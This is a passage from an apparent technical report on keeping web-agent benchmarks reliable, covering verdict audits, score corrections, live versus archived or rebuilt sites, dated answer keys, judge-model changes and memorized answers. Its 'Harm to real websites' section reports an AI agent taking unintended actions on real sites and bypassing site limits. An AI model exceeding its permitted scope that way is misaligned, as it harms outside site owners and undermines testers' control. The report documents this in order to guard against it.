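These intervals leave out disagreement among the labelers, which was considerable. On the 104 runs that everyone labeled, Claude judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each judged 13.5% wrong, and the other human group 20.2%. Kappa measures agreement and is 0 if labelers agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.59 between the two human groups but only 0.19 to 0.32 between a human group and a model. The 104 runs included every case on which the models disagreed, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary runs. Still, 46 of the final labels come from the models alone.

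*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why auditors should publish a count for each label. Annotators discarded 431 (26%) of the 1,674 search-agent runs that a judge model had marked wrong. Their reasons included checker errors and outdated answers, but also incomplete logs and runs with several equally serious mistakes. Without a count for each reason, the 26% can't be used to estimate how often the benchmarks were at fault.

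### The passes need checking too

Dong and colleagues audited only failures. Evidence from other benchmarks on false successes (passes that agents didn't earn) is mixed. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a manual check of every run in its experiments that passed the scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. The check found no false successes, although the scripts had rejected some good runs.

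In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), experts disagreed with 18.5% of the official verdicts on 496 tasks in which agents call software tools. On a simulated customer service benchmark, 11 of 112 verdicts were wrong. In eight of these, the agent had succeeded but was marked as failing, and in the other three it passed without completing the task. In one of those three, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent only transferred the customer to a human.

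Neither study tested agents on live websites, where false successes may be more or less common. An audit of a live benchmark should therefore sample passes and failures separately.

### Correcting a score

Suppose an agent passes 30% of the tasks on a live benchmark, and an audit finds that broken tasks cause 21.7% of its failures, the share found on AssistantBench. The agent failed 70% of the tasks, so about 15% of all tasks are broken (0.70 × 0.217). It therefore passed 30 of every 85 working tasks, or about 35%.

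Wrongly rejected successes call for a larger correction, because they count as passes instead of dropping out of the total. Let *p* be the reported pass rate, *q* the share of failures caused by broken tasks and *r* the share of failures that were really successes. If the recorded passes are all correct, the corrected rate is

(*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)) / (1 − *q*(1 − *p*)).

On WebArena, 21.7% of the audited failures were also wrong verdicts, but all of these were successes wrongly marked as failures. Correcting for them raises a reported success rate of 30% to 45%, rather than 35%. Correcting a score therefore requires the rate of each kind of error, not just the overall rate of wrong verdicts.

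A small audit leaves the corrected success rate uncertain. If the 21.7% comes from five broken tasks in 23 audited failures, the corrected rate could be between about 32% and 42%. If 200 audited failures had the same share of broken tasks, it would be between 34% and 37%. False successes could still cancel much of the correction. If a tenth of the agent's successes were false, its success rate on working tasks would be about 32%.

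The audited failures should also come from the agent whose score is in question. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's tasks are broken and the checker makes no mistakes. If an agent can do 30% of the working tasks, broken tasks account for only 7% of its failures. If it can do 90%, the share is 34%. Because this share rises as agents improve, an old audit of weaker agents will understate it.

### What to record during a run

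Auditors can judge an agent's run only from the records that were saved. When Dong and colleagues withheld the screenshots from their two AI labelers, GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and detected 8 wrongly rejected successes instead of 14. Claude changed 13 verdicts and detected 6 instead of 10. Maintainers should therefore save a screenshot at every step, along with the agent's actions and final answer.

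They also need the full output of each tool, including error pages and empty search results. Otherwise an auditor can't tell a dead search engine from a badly worded query. Liang and colleagues had to discard runs whose logs were cut off or missing the agent's reasoning. Full records also help auditors check passes. An early version of the *WebFovea* agent hit a CAPTCHA and answered from memory. If such an answer is right and the log records only the answer, the run looks like an ordinary success.

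Timestamps let auditors match a run to the state of the site on that day. The log should also include the browser's settings and the network's location. Pan and colleagues ran the same GPT-3.5 agent from three countries on 104 live tasks. It completed 16.5% of them from the United States, 21.2% from Singapore and 8.7% from the United Kingdom. Some of the difference may be chance, since the British figure represents nine completed tasks, but an auditor who didn't know the location could attribute all of it to the agent.

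*WebFovea* recommends storing each reference answer with a timestamped screenshot of the evidence for it. If an answer no longer matches the site, the screenshot shows whether the site changed or the answer was wrong from the start.

When AI models carry out the audit, it helps to separate gathering evidence from judging it. For the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues have one AI agent collect the task's specification, run records and user reports, and a second decide whether the task is at fault. They added the first agent because in pilot runs the auditing agent alone did not reliably notice that tasks had drifted.

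## Choosing between live, archived and rebuilt websites

Most of the broken tasks in these audits and re-checks came from live websites that had changed or that blocked the agent. A designer can avoid much of this by testing agents on pages that stay the same, but then has to show that success on those pages still predicts success on real ones. There are five main options, which the imaginary shop Northfell can illustrate:

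- **Live site.** The agent shops at the real Northfell on the day of the test.
- **Archived pages.** The agent sees saved copies of some of Northfell's pages. If nobody saved the page behind a link, the agent can't follow it.
- **Fixed document collection.** The agent searches the text of saved pages with a tool that the maintainers supply. It can look up the price of a tent but has no basket to put it in.
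- **Self-hosted copy.** The maintainers run a working replica of Northfell, basket included, on their own computers.
- **Generated site.** An AI model or a programmer makes up a new outdoor shop for the test.

The ratings in this table are rough judgments, and a careful design can improve on them.

| Environment | Realism | Repeatability | Control of leaks | Cost | Risk to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
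| Live site | High | Low | Poor | Low at first, then constant repairs | Real |
| Archived pages | Real content, little interaction | High | Good during the test | Low | Very low |
| Fixed document collection | Real text, nothing to operate | High | Good during the test | Moderate | Very low |
| Self-hosted copy | Working pages, but few sites | High | Good during the test | High | Very low if cut off from the internet |
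| Generated site | Uncertain | High | Good, and new tasks are easy to make | Low once the software exists | Very low if cut off from the internet |

### A fixed collection of documents

*BrowseComp-Plus*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, moves an existing test, OpenAI's BrowseComp, off the live web. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Agents usually look for the answers with a commercial search engine, whose owner can change its coverage or page ranking without notice.

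To find documents that support each answer, the researchers first gave OpenAI's o3 model every question with its answer and asked it for web pages that back up each clue. It produced no usable evidence for 124 questions, and for another 137 the researchers couldn't download at least one of the pages it cited. Fourteen students then checked the documents for the remaining 1,005 questions and marked the passages that support each clue. If something was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. The students' work took over 400 hours, and 830 questions passed.

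A collection with only the supporting documents would make searching too easy. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, ran those through a Google search service and added the results as distractors. The collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of about six supporting documents and 76 distractors per question.

In a check of the collection, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions when given the supporting documents directly. Annotators confirmed that the documents contain the answers to the rest. The benchmark therefore started with few broken tasks, if any, and its tasks can't break later because the collection is fixed.

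Because the documents stay the same, the researchers could also change only the search tool. BM25, an older method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an AI model, converts texts into lists of numbers to find documents close to the query in meaning. The table gives the percentage of questions agents answered correctly with each tool.

| Agent's model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
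|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.7 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3 | 36.8 |

Replacing BM25 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B raised GPT-5's accuracy by 14 points and more than doubled that of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. It also changed the ranking, moving Gemini 2.5 Pro from ahead of those two models to behind them. With a Google search service, GPT-5 scored 59.9%. On the live web, a change to a search engine could therefore raise or lower an agent's score by several points, and outsiders might mistake the difference for a change in the agent.

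Minor search settings also affect accuracy. Each search returned five documents, and the agents saw only the first 512 tokens (roughly 400 words) of each. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. Maintainers who keep the document set fixed should also fix the search tool, the number of results and how much of each document the agent can read.

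A fixed collection prevents agents from finding leaked answers online during the test (search-time contamination), but not from using answers memorized in training. GPT-5 answered 26.2% of the questions without a search tool.

The move to a fixed collection also changed what the benchmark measures. About a third of the original questions were dropped, mostly because nobody could assemble the evidence for them, and they may well have been harder than average. Scores on the remaining 830 questions therefore shouldn't be compared directly with scores on all 1,266. Because the collection consists of text, it doesn't test whether an agent can use menus, forms or interactive charts.

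### Several versions of the same site

Agents can fill baskets and place orders on a self-hosted copy of a website, but building one is expensive. TimeWarp, which tests how redesigns affect agents, has six versions of each site. Storing six full copies of a large site would take a lot of space. The encyclopedia in WebArena is 89 GB, so six copies would need about half a terabyte. TimeWarp instead uses one set of data per site with six interchangeable page designs. Ishmam and Marino still estimate that each site cost about six times as much to create as one in a conventional benchmark.

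They wrote 231 goals that make sense in every design, which gives 1,386 tasks. The designs differ in how they work as well as how they look. In the oldest encyclopedia, the search box is at the bottom of the page and accepts only exact matches. In the 2024 version of the news site, an agent has to click an icon before a search box appears. The shop's 2025 version has pop-up advertisements.

How much a website's design matters depends on whether the agent works from screenshots or code. Using screenshots with labels on the clickable elements, Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small model that can work from images or text, completed 2.6% of tasks in the oldest designs and 21.4% in the designs from around 2015. When it read the pages' code instead, it completed between 20.4% and 27.8% of tasks across all six versions. People completed about 97%.

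Ishmam and Marino also trained a text-based model, Qwen-3 4B, on successful runs in the oldest designs only. It then completed 23.0% of tasks in those designs, but its completion rate in the fifth version fell from 18.8% to 9.7%. When they trained it on five versions together, it completed 30% to 32% of tasks in those five and 29.7% in a sixth that was left out of training. A developer who tunes an agent to a single frozen copy could therefore raise its benchmark score while making it worse on other sites.

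All these agents used small open models, and none completed more than 41% of the tasks in any version. The strongest agents of late 2026 may cope much better with an unfamiliar design, so these effects may not be as large for them.

Ishmam and Marino argue against studying redesigns on the live web. Large changes to websites take a long time, so researchers would have to repeat an experiment over years, and the correct answers would change along with the layout. CAPTCHAs would block some runs. Ishmam and Marino also considered the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages, but links to pages it never saved lead to errors, and it limits how many requests a tester can make.

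Their argument is convincing for anyone who wants to isolate the effect of a redesign, because a live site's layout, data and bot defenses can all change at once. Live tests are still needed, since past designs can't show what next year's websites will look like.

### Generated sites

TimeWarp was limited to three sites because each needed six versions. Fully automated systems can produce many more sites. In *WebForge*, one AI agent plans a task and a second builds a website for it. A third adds nuisances such as pop-ups, cookie notices and slow loading, and a fourth follows the intended solution in a real browser to check that it works. The system generated 1,260 tasks, of which 934 passed this check.

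The finished sites are files that a tester opens in a browser, so no outside company can change or block them. They also need no human labeling. By comparison, *WebForge* estimates that TheAgentCompany, a hand-built simulation of a company with 175 tasks, took about 3,000 person-hours, or roughly 17 hours per task. Maintainers can also generate replacements when tasks leak, but the generated sites contain some real data, so a model may already have learned some of the answers.

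It is less clear how realistic the sites are. *WebForge* tested 14 model configurations on them, and accuracy ranged from 12.7% to 75.9%. The tasks separate strong models from weak ones, but these results don't show that a model that does well on generated shops would do well on real ones. Sites that AI models write may be unusually easy for AI models to use, and pop-ups added by rule may be more predictable than real ones.

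A self-hosted copy can at least be compared with its original. *WebAnything* (2026), a collection of 244 websites rebuilt from real ones, compares copies with a stored reference in the same browser and at the same window size. The tests are separate from those used during construction, so a copy can't pass merely because its builders fixed the problems their own checks found. The evaluation also counts missing pages and failed tests instead of dropping them, which makes the results worse but fairer.

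### When the frozen web stops resembling the real one

Even a perfect copy of a website becomes less realistic as the original changes. *LiveWeb-IE* (2026) measured this effect with 100 pages saved in the early 2010s, ten from each of ten sites. It used only pages whose live versions in November 2025 still contained the same answer. Systems that use an AI model to extract facts from web pages did worse on the live versions. Their F1 score, which is lower when a system misses right answers or gives wrong ones, fell by 15% to 17% on average for the baseline methods and by 8% to 9% for a method called VGS.

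The drop is fairly small for more than a decade of change, but the sample left out every page whose answer had changed or disappeared, and the systems only had to read pages already found for them. *WebRetriever* (2026) argues that saved pages are a poor test of how agents explore a site and cope with changes to it. Neither ability mattered much in the *LiveWeb-IE* comparison, so web agents could lose more than these systems did.

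Maintainers can either test agents on several versions of a site, as in TimeWarp, or keep a frozen benchmark and regularly check it against live sites. Testing on several versions shows whether a high score depends on one particular design.

*WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 870 data-analysis tasks on 29 websites. One track uses the live sites, and the other uses self-hosted copies of some of them. A reviewer checked that each task could be solved on the live site and on the copy, if there was one. During live runs, the researchers save the pages, downloaded files and agent's actions so that people can audit the results later. Since only some sites have copies, a comparison of the tracks should use only the tasks that appear in both.

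Maintaining two full tracks takes a lot of work. A simpler design has a frozen core of tasks that every agent attempts and a small sample of the same tasks on the live sites. The maintainers draw the sample from all the sites, because tasks on one site tend to break together, and leave out any task that would alter a real site. They update the live answers just before each test and run an agent on both sets within a few days.

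The frozen and live sets should use the same checker. Since it can't read a real shop's database, it shouldn't read the copy's either. Improving the checker could make the gap between frozen and live scores less accurate. Wang and colleagues found that making two agents' scores more accurate can have this effect on the difference between them, because the original errors had partly canceled out. Maintainers who change the checker should therefore rescore both sets of runs and check a sample of each by hand.

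### Reading a widening gap

Suppose the live sample has 100 tasks, each with a frozen counterpart. In January, agent A passes 60 of the frozen tasks and 52 of the live ones, a gap of eight points. In July, a newer agent B passes 75 frozen tasks and 55 live ones, a gap of 20 points. The gap may be wider because the frozen tasks are out of date, but there are other possible explanations.

The maintainers should first look for broken live tasks. They can retry by hand the live tasks that agent B failed, but they also need to read its logs, since a site may block an agent and let a person through. Suppose they find ten broken tasks and remove them from both the frozen and live sets. On the remaining 90, agent B passes 68 frozen tasks (76%) and 55 live ones (61%), so the gap is only about 14 points.

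Next, they can run agent A again, unchanged, on the same 90 tasks. If its gap has also grown to about 14 points, the live sites have probably become harder for agents while the copies stayed the same, and the maintainers should update the copies. If agent A's gap is still about eight points, changes to the sites are a less likely explanation. Agent B may instead be unusually good at the frozen tasks, perhaps because its developer trained it on them or the answers leaked.

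This comparison works only if agent A is still available. Companies withdraw their models, so a model that the maintainers can download and store is a better choice for the repeated runs, even if it is weaker than the best commercial ones. The maintainers also need to save the software around the model.

With so few tasks, chance can produce large differences. If each agent's frozen and live results differ on a quarter of the tasks, the 95% margin of error on agent B's 14-point gap is about ten points. The margin on the six-point difference between the two agents' gaps is about 14 points if their results vary independently, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Reducing that margin to six points would take about 500 tasks. A live sample of 100 tasks can reveal a large problem but is often too small to identify the cause.

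A steady gap can also be misleading, because leaks can raise the live score by as much as broken tasks lower it. The gap can also be reversed, as it was with the offline version of WebVoyager.

### Harm to real websites

Live testing can affect people who never agreed to take part. The tasks that Hsu and colleagues describe include deleting a customer's review, buying a laptop and posting a result on Reddit. These actions are harmless on a self-hosted copy, which the maintainers can reset, but on a live site the agent might delete a real customer's review or place an order that someone has to cancel.

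Agents may also take actions that their task doesn't call for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by Claude on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, with minimal real-world impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company then suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

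Choosing harmless tasks is therefore not enough. Testers who need live sites should use tasks that only require reading, block form submissions with software that the agent can't change, and have someone monitor the runs and stop them if necessary. If a test requires the agent to submit something, testers need the site owner's permission.

Tests on self-hosted copies need safeguards too, because an agent with internet access can leave the copy and reach real sites. *WebAnything* turns off outside network access during its interaction tests, which also stops a copy from loading content from the original site.

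However, if developers never test agents on real sites, customers may be the first to discover how the agents behave there. A small, closely supervised live sample reduces that risk and exposes far fewer websites to the agents than a full live benchmark would.

### Matching the environment to the purpose

| Purpose of the test | Environment | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Find out how well agents work on today's web | Live sites, with tasks that only require reading | Test all agents in the same few days |
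| Test whether an agent can choose the next step on a page | Archived pages | Don't treat the result as success on whole tasks |
| Compare how well agents research a question | Fixed document collection | Give every agent the same search tool |
| Compare search tools | Fixed document collection | Keep the agent the same |
| Measure the effect of a redesign | Several versions of a self-hosted site | Keep the tasks and data the same |
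| Test buying, posting or deleting | Self-hosted copy | Cut it off from the internet and reset it after each run |
| Look for harmful or unauthorized actions | Self-hosted copy or generated site | Cut it off from the internet |
| Produce many new tasks quickly | Generated sites | Compare some results with real sites |
| Follow progress over several years | Frozen core with a live sample | Keep an old agent that can run again |
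| Decide whether an agent needs extra safeguards | Frozen core with a live sample | Rule out broken tasks before trusting a low score |

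## Writing tasks and answer keys that survive change

The correct answer to a task on a live website can change between tests, so maintainers have to decide beforehand what will count as correct. The table shows their four main options, applied to the tent task at the imaginary shop Northfell.

| Approach | What the task becomes | What settles the right answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable facts | Find the weight of the 2024 model of the Lark 2 | A stored answer that shouldn't change | No questions about current prices or stock |
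| Relative dates | Hire a tent for three nights, starting 20 days after the test | The site on the day of the test | Somebody still has to find out what is correct |
| Dated answers | Find the cheapest tent, as before | The stored answer that held on that day | Regular re-checks |
| Fixed criteria | Recommend a tent under 2 kg and $250 that is in stock, with a link | The page the agent cites | A complicated checker that can make mistakes |

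### Asking only for stable facts

For *AssistantBench*, Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) collected 214 questions that take a person several minutes of browsing. They removed questions whose answers were likely to change soon and added dates to others. One question asks which Vanguard fund rose most between 2013 and 2023, so its answer should never need updating.

By the researchers' count, only 43.5% of the questions include a date that fixes the answer permanently. Another 15.4% have answers that are very unlikely to change for a few years, and the remaining 41.1% have answers that should hold for about a year, such as business details. About 88 answers were due for a check by the summer of 2025. Adding a date to a question works only if the website keeps old records. Northfell doesn't show last January's prices, so an agent can't look up which tent was cheapest then.

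This approach excludes many tasks people want a web agent to do. Yoran and colleagues had to leave out a question about whether any Billy Joel tickets under $100 were still available. Xue and colleagues object that the approach also rules out tasks with no answer to report, such as filling in a form.

Leaving out tasks that depend on changing information can favor the kinds of agent that do worse on them. In *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 long search tasks, 57 explicitly depend on such information. Most of the systems tested did worse on these 57 than on the rest. People and OpenAI's Operator, which works in a browser, did about as well on them or better.

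Models may also already know stable facts. On AssistantBench, GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.2% without web access, while the researchers' own web agent scored 11.1%. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which gives partial credit for a wrong number if it is close. A guess of twice the correct figure gets about 70% of the points. This favored GPT-4 Turbo, which answered 89.5% of the questions, while the agent answered only 35.9%. When only exact answers counted, GPT-4 Turbo scored 8.3% and the agent scored 5.5%.

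Questions with stable answers are useful for testing whether agents can cope with a redesign. *LiveWeb-IE* asks for values that should stay the same but requires systems to open the current page, so the answer key remains correct when the layout changes. Stable answers still need maintenance. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) describes a benchmark whose tasks are meant to depend on no particular date or website, but 20 of them rely on stored answers taken from websites, and people have to re-check those answers by hand.

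### Using dates relative to the test

For *Emergence WebVoyager*, two annotators independently audited each of WebVoyager's 643 tasks. They found more than 75 with fixed dates, many of which had already passed. Other teams had updated such dates in different ways. One added eight months, and many didn't explain what they had done. A more distant date makes the task harder because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month.

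The researchers replaced fixed dates with templates. One original task asked for a hotel in Bali with free WiFi and air conditioning from January 1 to January 4, 2024. The new version names Booking.com as the site and asks for a stay that begins 20 days after the test and ends 24 days after it. A script fills in the dates, which in the published example are May 20 to May 24, 2025. The researchers also changed how tasks refer to times of day, so a search for locksmiths "open now" became a search for locksmiths open at 10 a.m.

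The hotel template lengthens the stay from three nights to four. It also keeps the number of days until check-in constant while letting the season vary. An agent tested on December 5 would have to find a room from December 25 to 29, when hotels may be full. Maintainers can keep the number of nights and the day of the week the same, and run tests they want to compare at the same time of year. They should save the filled-in task with each run, since the template alone doesn't show which dates the agent received.

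New dates can't repair every old task, as the 55 WebVoyager tasks that *RMSWeb* dropped show.

Templates also don't supply the answers, since nobody knows in advance which hotels in Bali will have rooms. *Emergence WebVoyager* therefore uses human graders, who follow written success criteria for each task. The graders agreed on 95.9% of verdicts, which suggests that the criteria are clear. But they have to review every run of the benchmark's 535 tasks.

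### Why Operator's score was lower

Operator scored 68.6% on *Emergence WebVoyager*, while OpenAI had reported 87% on WebVoyager. Drift can't explain the whole gap, because much more than the websites differed between the two tests:

- **Tasks.** The researchers considered about 15% of the original tasks too easy, such as looking up the 100-meter world record. They replaced easy tasks with harder ones.
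- **Websites.** Each new task names a site, and an agent fails if it finds the answer elsewhere. The original tasks allowed agents to switch to another site or a search engine.
- **Grading.** OpenAI had removed an unknown number of tasks, and its grading method is also unknown.
- **Agent.** OpenAI may have updated Operator between the two tests.

A rough calculation shows how much of the drop in Operator's score the change of tasks could explain. Suppose OpenAI's 87% was accurate and Operator passed all of the easy 15%. It then passed 72 of every 85 other tasks, or about 85%. About 10% of the new tasks call for deeper reasoning or more complicated navigation. If Operator failed all of those and still passed 85% of the rest, it would score 76%. Even under these extreme assumptions, nearly eight points of the drop are unexplained, and we can't tell from the two totals how much of that came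 from the website rule, the grading, the agent or drift.

The templates should also have reduced one effect of drift, since Operator no longer had to book rooms for past dates. To isolate the effect of changed websites, researchers would have to keep the tasks, grading and agent the same.

### Storing answers with their dates

Maintainers who want to ask about current prices can store each answer with the date they confirmed it, its source page and a screenshot. When the answer changes, they should add a new entry and keep the old one. Northfell's answer key might list the Lark 2 at $189 from January 10 to May 3, and the Heron at $199 from May 3 onward. The checker grades each run against the answer that was correct that day, so a correct run from February stays correct.

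Keeping old answers also helps identify when an agent probably didn't read the shop's page. An agent that reports the Lark 2's old price of $189 in June may have relied on memory or a leaked answer.

The weakness of periodic checks is that maintainers usually know only that an answer changed at some point between two checks. Suppose each stored answer has a 2% chance of changing in any month. If maintainers check every six months, about 11% of the answers will be out of date just before a check, and about 6% on average. With monthly checks, about 2% will be out of date just before each check.

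Answers need to be checked on different schedules, which maintainers could base on the groups that Yoran and colleagues used. They could check business details and prices on the day of each test, and slower-changing facts once a year. For facts with a fixed date, they only need to make sure that the page still exists. If an agent's answer differs from a stored answer that nobody has checked recently, a person should look at the site before counting the run as a failure.

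### Fixing the criteria instead of the answer

A stored answer is impractical when many answers would be right. If a user wants three light tents for under $650 in total, there may be dozens of good combinations, and they change whenever a tent goes on sale. Maintainers can instead store the conditions an answer must meet and let the agent choose the tents.

*Mind2Web 2* grades answers with a separate script for each task. An AI model first extracts the names, prices and links from the agent's answer. It then checks each claim, where possible against the text and a screenshot of the page the agent cited. Each check gives a yes or no.

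The script arranges these checks in a tree and works upward from the smallest ones. If any condition marked critical under a branch fails, the branch scores 0. If they all pass, the branch gets the average score of its non-critical parts, or 1 if it has none. For the three tents, the total price would be critical and each tent a non-critical part. An answer within the budget with two suitable tents would score two thirds, and any answer over the budget would score 0. An answer counts as a success only if it scores 1.

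These trees average 50 nodes, and the largest has 603. The tasks and scripts took at least 1,000 hours of human work, even though an AI model wrote the first drafts of the scripts.

The researchers tested the judge on 30 answers, which involved 720 individual checks. A human evaluator disagreed with the judge on 35 checks, but a second reviewer found that the human was wrong in 27 of those cases. The researchers counted seven errors by the judge, which means 99% of the checks were correct. That figure may be slightly too high, because the second reviewer had experience developing these judges and looked only at the disagreements. If the evaluator and the judge made the same mistake, nobody would have noticed.

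The 99% also applies to single checks, not whole tasks, which have 34 checks on average. If errors were independent, the judge would get all 34 right about 72% of the time. Errors probably cluster, and some don't affect the final verdict, so accuracy on whole tasks may be higher. Maintainers should measure it directly.

Checking answers against cited pages limits which questions a benchmark can use. The Lark 2 tent's page can show its price but not that every other tent costs more. *Mind2Web 2* therefore avoids words such as "cheapest" unless a fixed set of sources is enough to verify the answer. It also excludes tasks whose answers change constantly, such as exchange rates.

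### Three kinds of check in EverydayBench

EverydayBench, by Huang and colleagues, applies the same principle to 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing products, planning trips and preparing files. At least three people worked on each task and agreed on its criteria before the agents ran. The tasks have an average of 7.6 criteria each, which the benchmark checks in three ways:

- **Direct tests.** A program checks anything that it can settle from the agent's output alone, such as arithmetic or the format of a file.
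- **Source checks.** A judge model compares factual claims with the web pages that the agent cites, as they stand at the time of judging.
- **Rubric scores.** A judge model rates each part of the finished work from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of poor, partial and full success. It also sees the results of the other two checks.

One task is to find one to three studio apartments to rent. A program recalculates the monthly cost and the cash needed to move in. The judge model checks each property's own listing for the rent and available date, then uses the rubric to rate the quality of the recommendation.

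A run passes if its weighted score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3. The best agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and with Claude Fable 5.1, each passed 54.55% of the tasks. Pass rates depend heavily on the cutoff. Across the 19 configurations on the main leaderboard, 31.72% of runs passed at 85%, but 53.86% would have passed at 75% and only 7.38% at 95%. The ranking hardly changed for cutoffs between 75% and 90%. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing agents than for deciding whether one has reached a fixed level of ability.

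To test the judge, the researchers inserted 472 errors into agents' work, such as a wrong price or a link to the wrong page. The full method caught 90.7% of them, compared with 80.7% for a judge that gave one overall score. The full method also raised false alarms on 14 of 120 unaltered items. The researchers didn't measure false alarms for the simpler judge, so some of the full method's advantage may come from judging all work more strictly.

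### Judging at once or saving the pages

EverydayBench uses current web pages, so the score depends on when the runs are judged. When Huang and colleagues rejudged one unchanged set of runs, its mean score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. Fresh runs judged promptly showed no systematic decline. Random variation in the judge is unlikely to explain the drop, because scores varied by less than one point when another set of runs was judged five times. The recorded runs lost points for claims that may have been correct when the agents made them.

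If a laboratory ran two equally good agents on the same day but judged one of them 20 days late, that agent could thus score about six points lower. Huang and colleagues regard the lower score as meaningful because outdated advice is less useful to someone who acts on it. That is reasonable for measuring how long an agent's work stays useful, but the late score is wrong as a measure of how well the agent worked on the day.

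Maintainers should therefore judge each run immediately, or save the cited pages with the run and judge it from those copies. The experiment doesn't show how long a delay is safe, because its first late measurement came after 20 days.

*Mind2Web 2* saves the text and screenshots of all cited pages before judging, and people open any pages that block automated visits. Having the test software save each page while the agent is using it would be safer still, because a price can change before a later visit. The software should also open collapsed sections. A human check of 720 results found seven errors by the judge, four of which occurred because the relevant text was hidden in such sections.

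Saved pages also help when a link doesn't work. *Mind2Web 2* treats a claim as unsupported if the judge can't open the cited page, which is unfair to an agent that read the page before the site went down. EverydayBench marks the claim as unverified instead, which could let an agent benefit from an invented link. A record of the pages the agent opened would distinguish invented links from pages that later went down.

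### Testing a new judge model

Even with good criteria and saved pages, verdicts can change when maintainers have to replace the judge model. *Mind2Web 2*, for example, reports 99% accuracy with o4-mini as the judge, but OpenAI has scheduled that model for shutdown. Any replacement needs its own test against human labels.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three AI models as judges of research proposals. They found that a newer judge isn't necessarily stricter. They also distinguish three problems, each with its own remedy:

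- **All scores shift by a similar amount.** Qwen 3.6 was somewhat more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Maintainers can correct for such a shift.
- **The order changes.** Some proposals overtake others, and no general correction can restore the old order. Maintainers have to score the old work again with the new judge.
- **The judge stops distinguishing good work from bad.** The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of proposals the same score. Maintainers shouldn't use such a judge.

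The Mistral model could still tell good work from bad when it judged code, so a judge's record on one kind of task is weak evidence of how it will do on another. Zhang and Yang recommend a trial of about 200 judgments on the work in question before switching. Their findings about particular models may not apply to web tasks, but the trial is small enough to copy.

For a pass-or-fail benchmark, the trial should count wrong passes and wrong failures separately. Xue and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with human graders on 81.8% of Operator's runs and o4-mini on 83.7%, but the success rates the two judges gave Operator differed by 13.5 percentage points. Together with the human graders' results, these figures imply that GPT-4o wrongly passed about 14% of all runs and wrongly failed 4%, while o4-mini wrongly passed 7% and wrongly failed 10%.

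Newer models aren't always better judges. Huang and colleagues compared GPT-5.4, their main judge, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol with human annotators, using a form of kappa that penalizes near misses less than larger disagreements. For source checks, average kappa with the two annotators was 0.71 for GPT-5.4 and 0.68 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For rubric scores, it was 0.63 for GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The main test had only 90 source checks and 72 rubric scores, so these differences are too small to decide between the models.

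Even if the judge model stays the same, its agreement with people can also fall when the cases it grades change, as *PromptOps* (2026) describes. This can easily happen with web agents. Xue and colleagues found that two older judging methods agreed less with people as Operator's runs grew longer, partly because one of them used only the final screenshot. Maintainers should therefore repeat the human check when a new kind of agent arrives. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a commercial system in which people label about 300 new items every week, which is more often than most benchmarks will need.

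The best time to test a replacement judge is while the old one is still available. Maintainers can have people label about 200 stored runs from different agents and sites without seeing either judge's verdicts. They should run the old judge twice to see how much its verdicts vary by chance, then run the new one. If the new judge disagrees with people on 15% of the runs, the margin of error is about five points, so 200 runs will reveal a large change but could miss a small one. Maintainers should keep the judge's instructions the same during the trial. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates a change of judge by keeping the model and telling it to choose the lower score when in doubt, a change that would not show up in a record of the model's name alone.

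## Finding leaked and memorized answers

Even the best checker accepts a correct answer regardless of how the agent got it. The agent may have memorized the test item in training, found it online during the test, or known enough about the subject to answer without searching. All three raise the score on a benchmark that is supposed to measure searching, but each requires a different test. The table shows these cases for the tent task at the imaginary shop Northfell.

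| Problem | What happens on the tent task | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Answer learned in training | The model names the Lark 2 because its training data included the task and its answer | Remove all tools, then change a detail in each question the model got right |
| Answer found during the test (search-time contamination) | The agent searches for the task's wording and opens a page that lists the answer | Look for such pages in the log, then block them and run the task again |
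| Broad knowledge | The model knows Northfell's tents well enough to pick the Lark 2 unaided | Remove all tools, then compare with questions about facts too recent for the model to know |

A closed-book check, which tests a model with all tools removed, can't by itself show whether a correct answer comes from memorizing the test item or from broad knowledge. Changing a detail of the task helps distinguish the two. Suppose a task asks for a Northfell tent that weighs no more than 2 kg, and the answer is the 1.8 kg Lark 2. If the limit drops to 1.5 kg, a model that memorized the task may still name the Lark 2, while one that knows Northfell's range will name a lighter tent. One question proves little, so maintainers should compare accuracy on a few dozen original tasks with accuracy on equally hard altered versions.

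A model's developer can also search the training data for the test's text. This finds copies of the test, but *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of how much search agents already know, points out that such a search doesn't detect a model that learned the same facts from other pages.

### Answers found during the test

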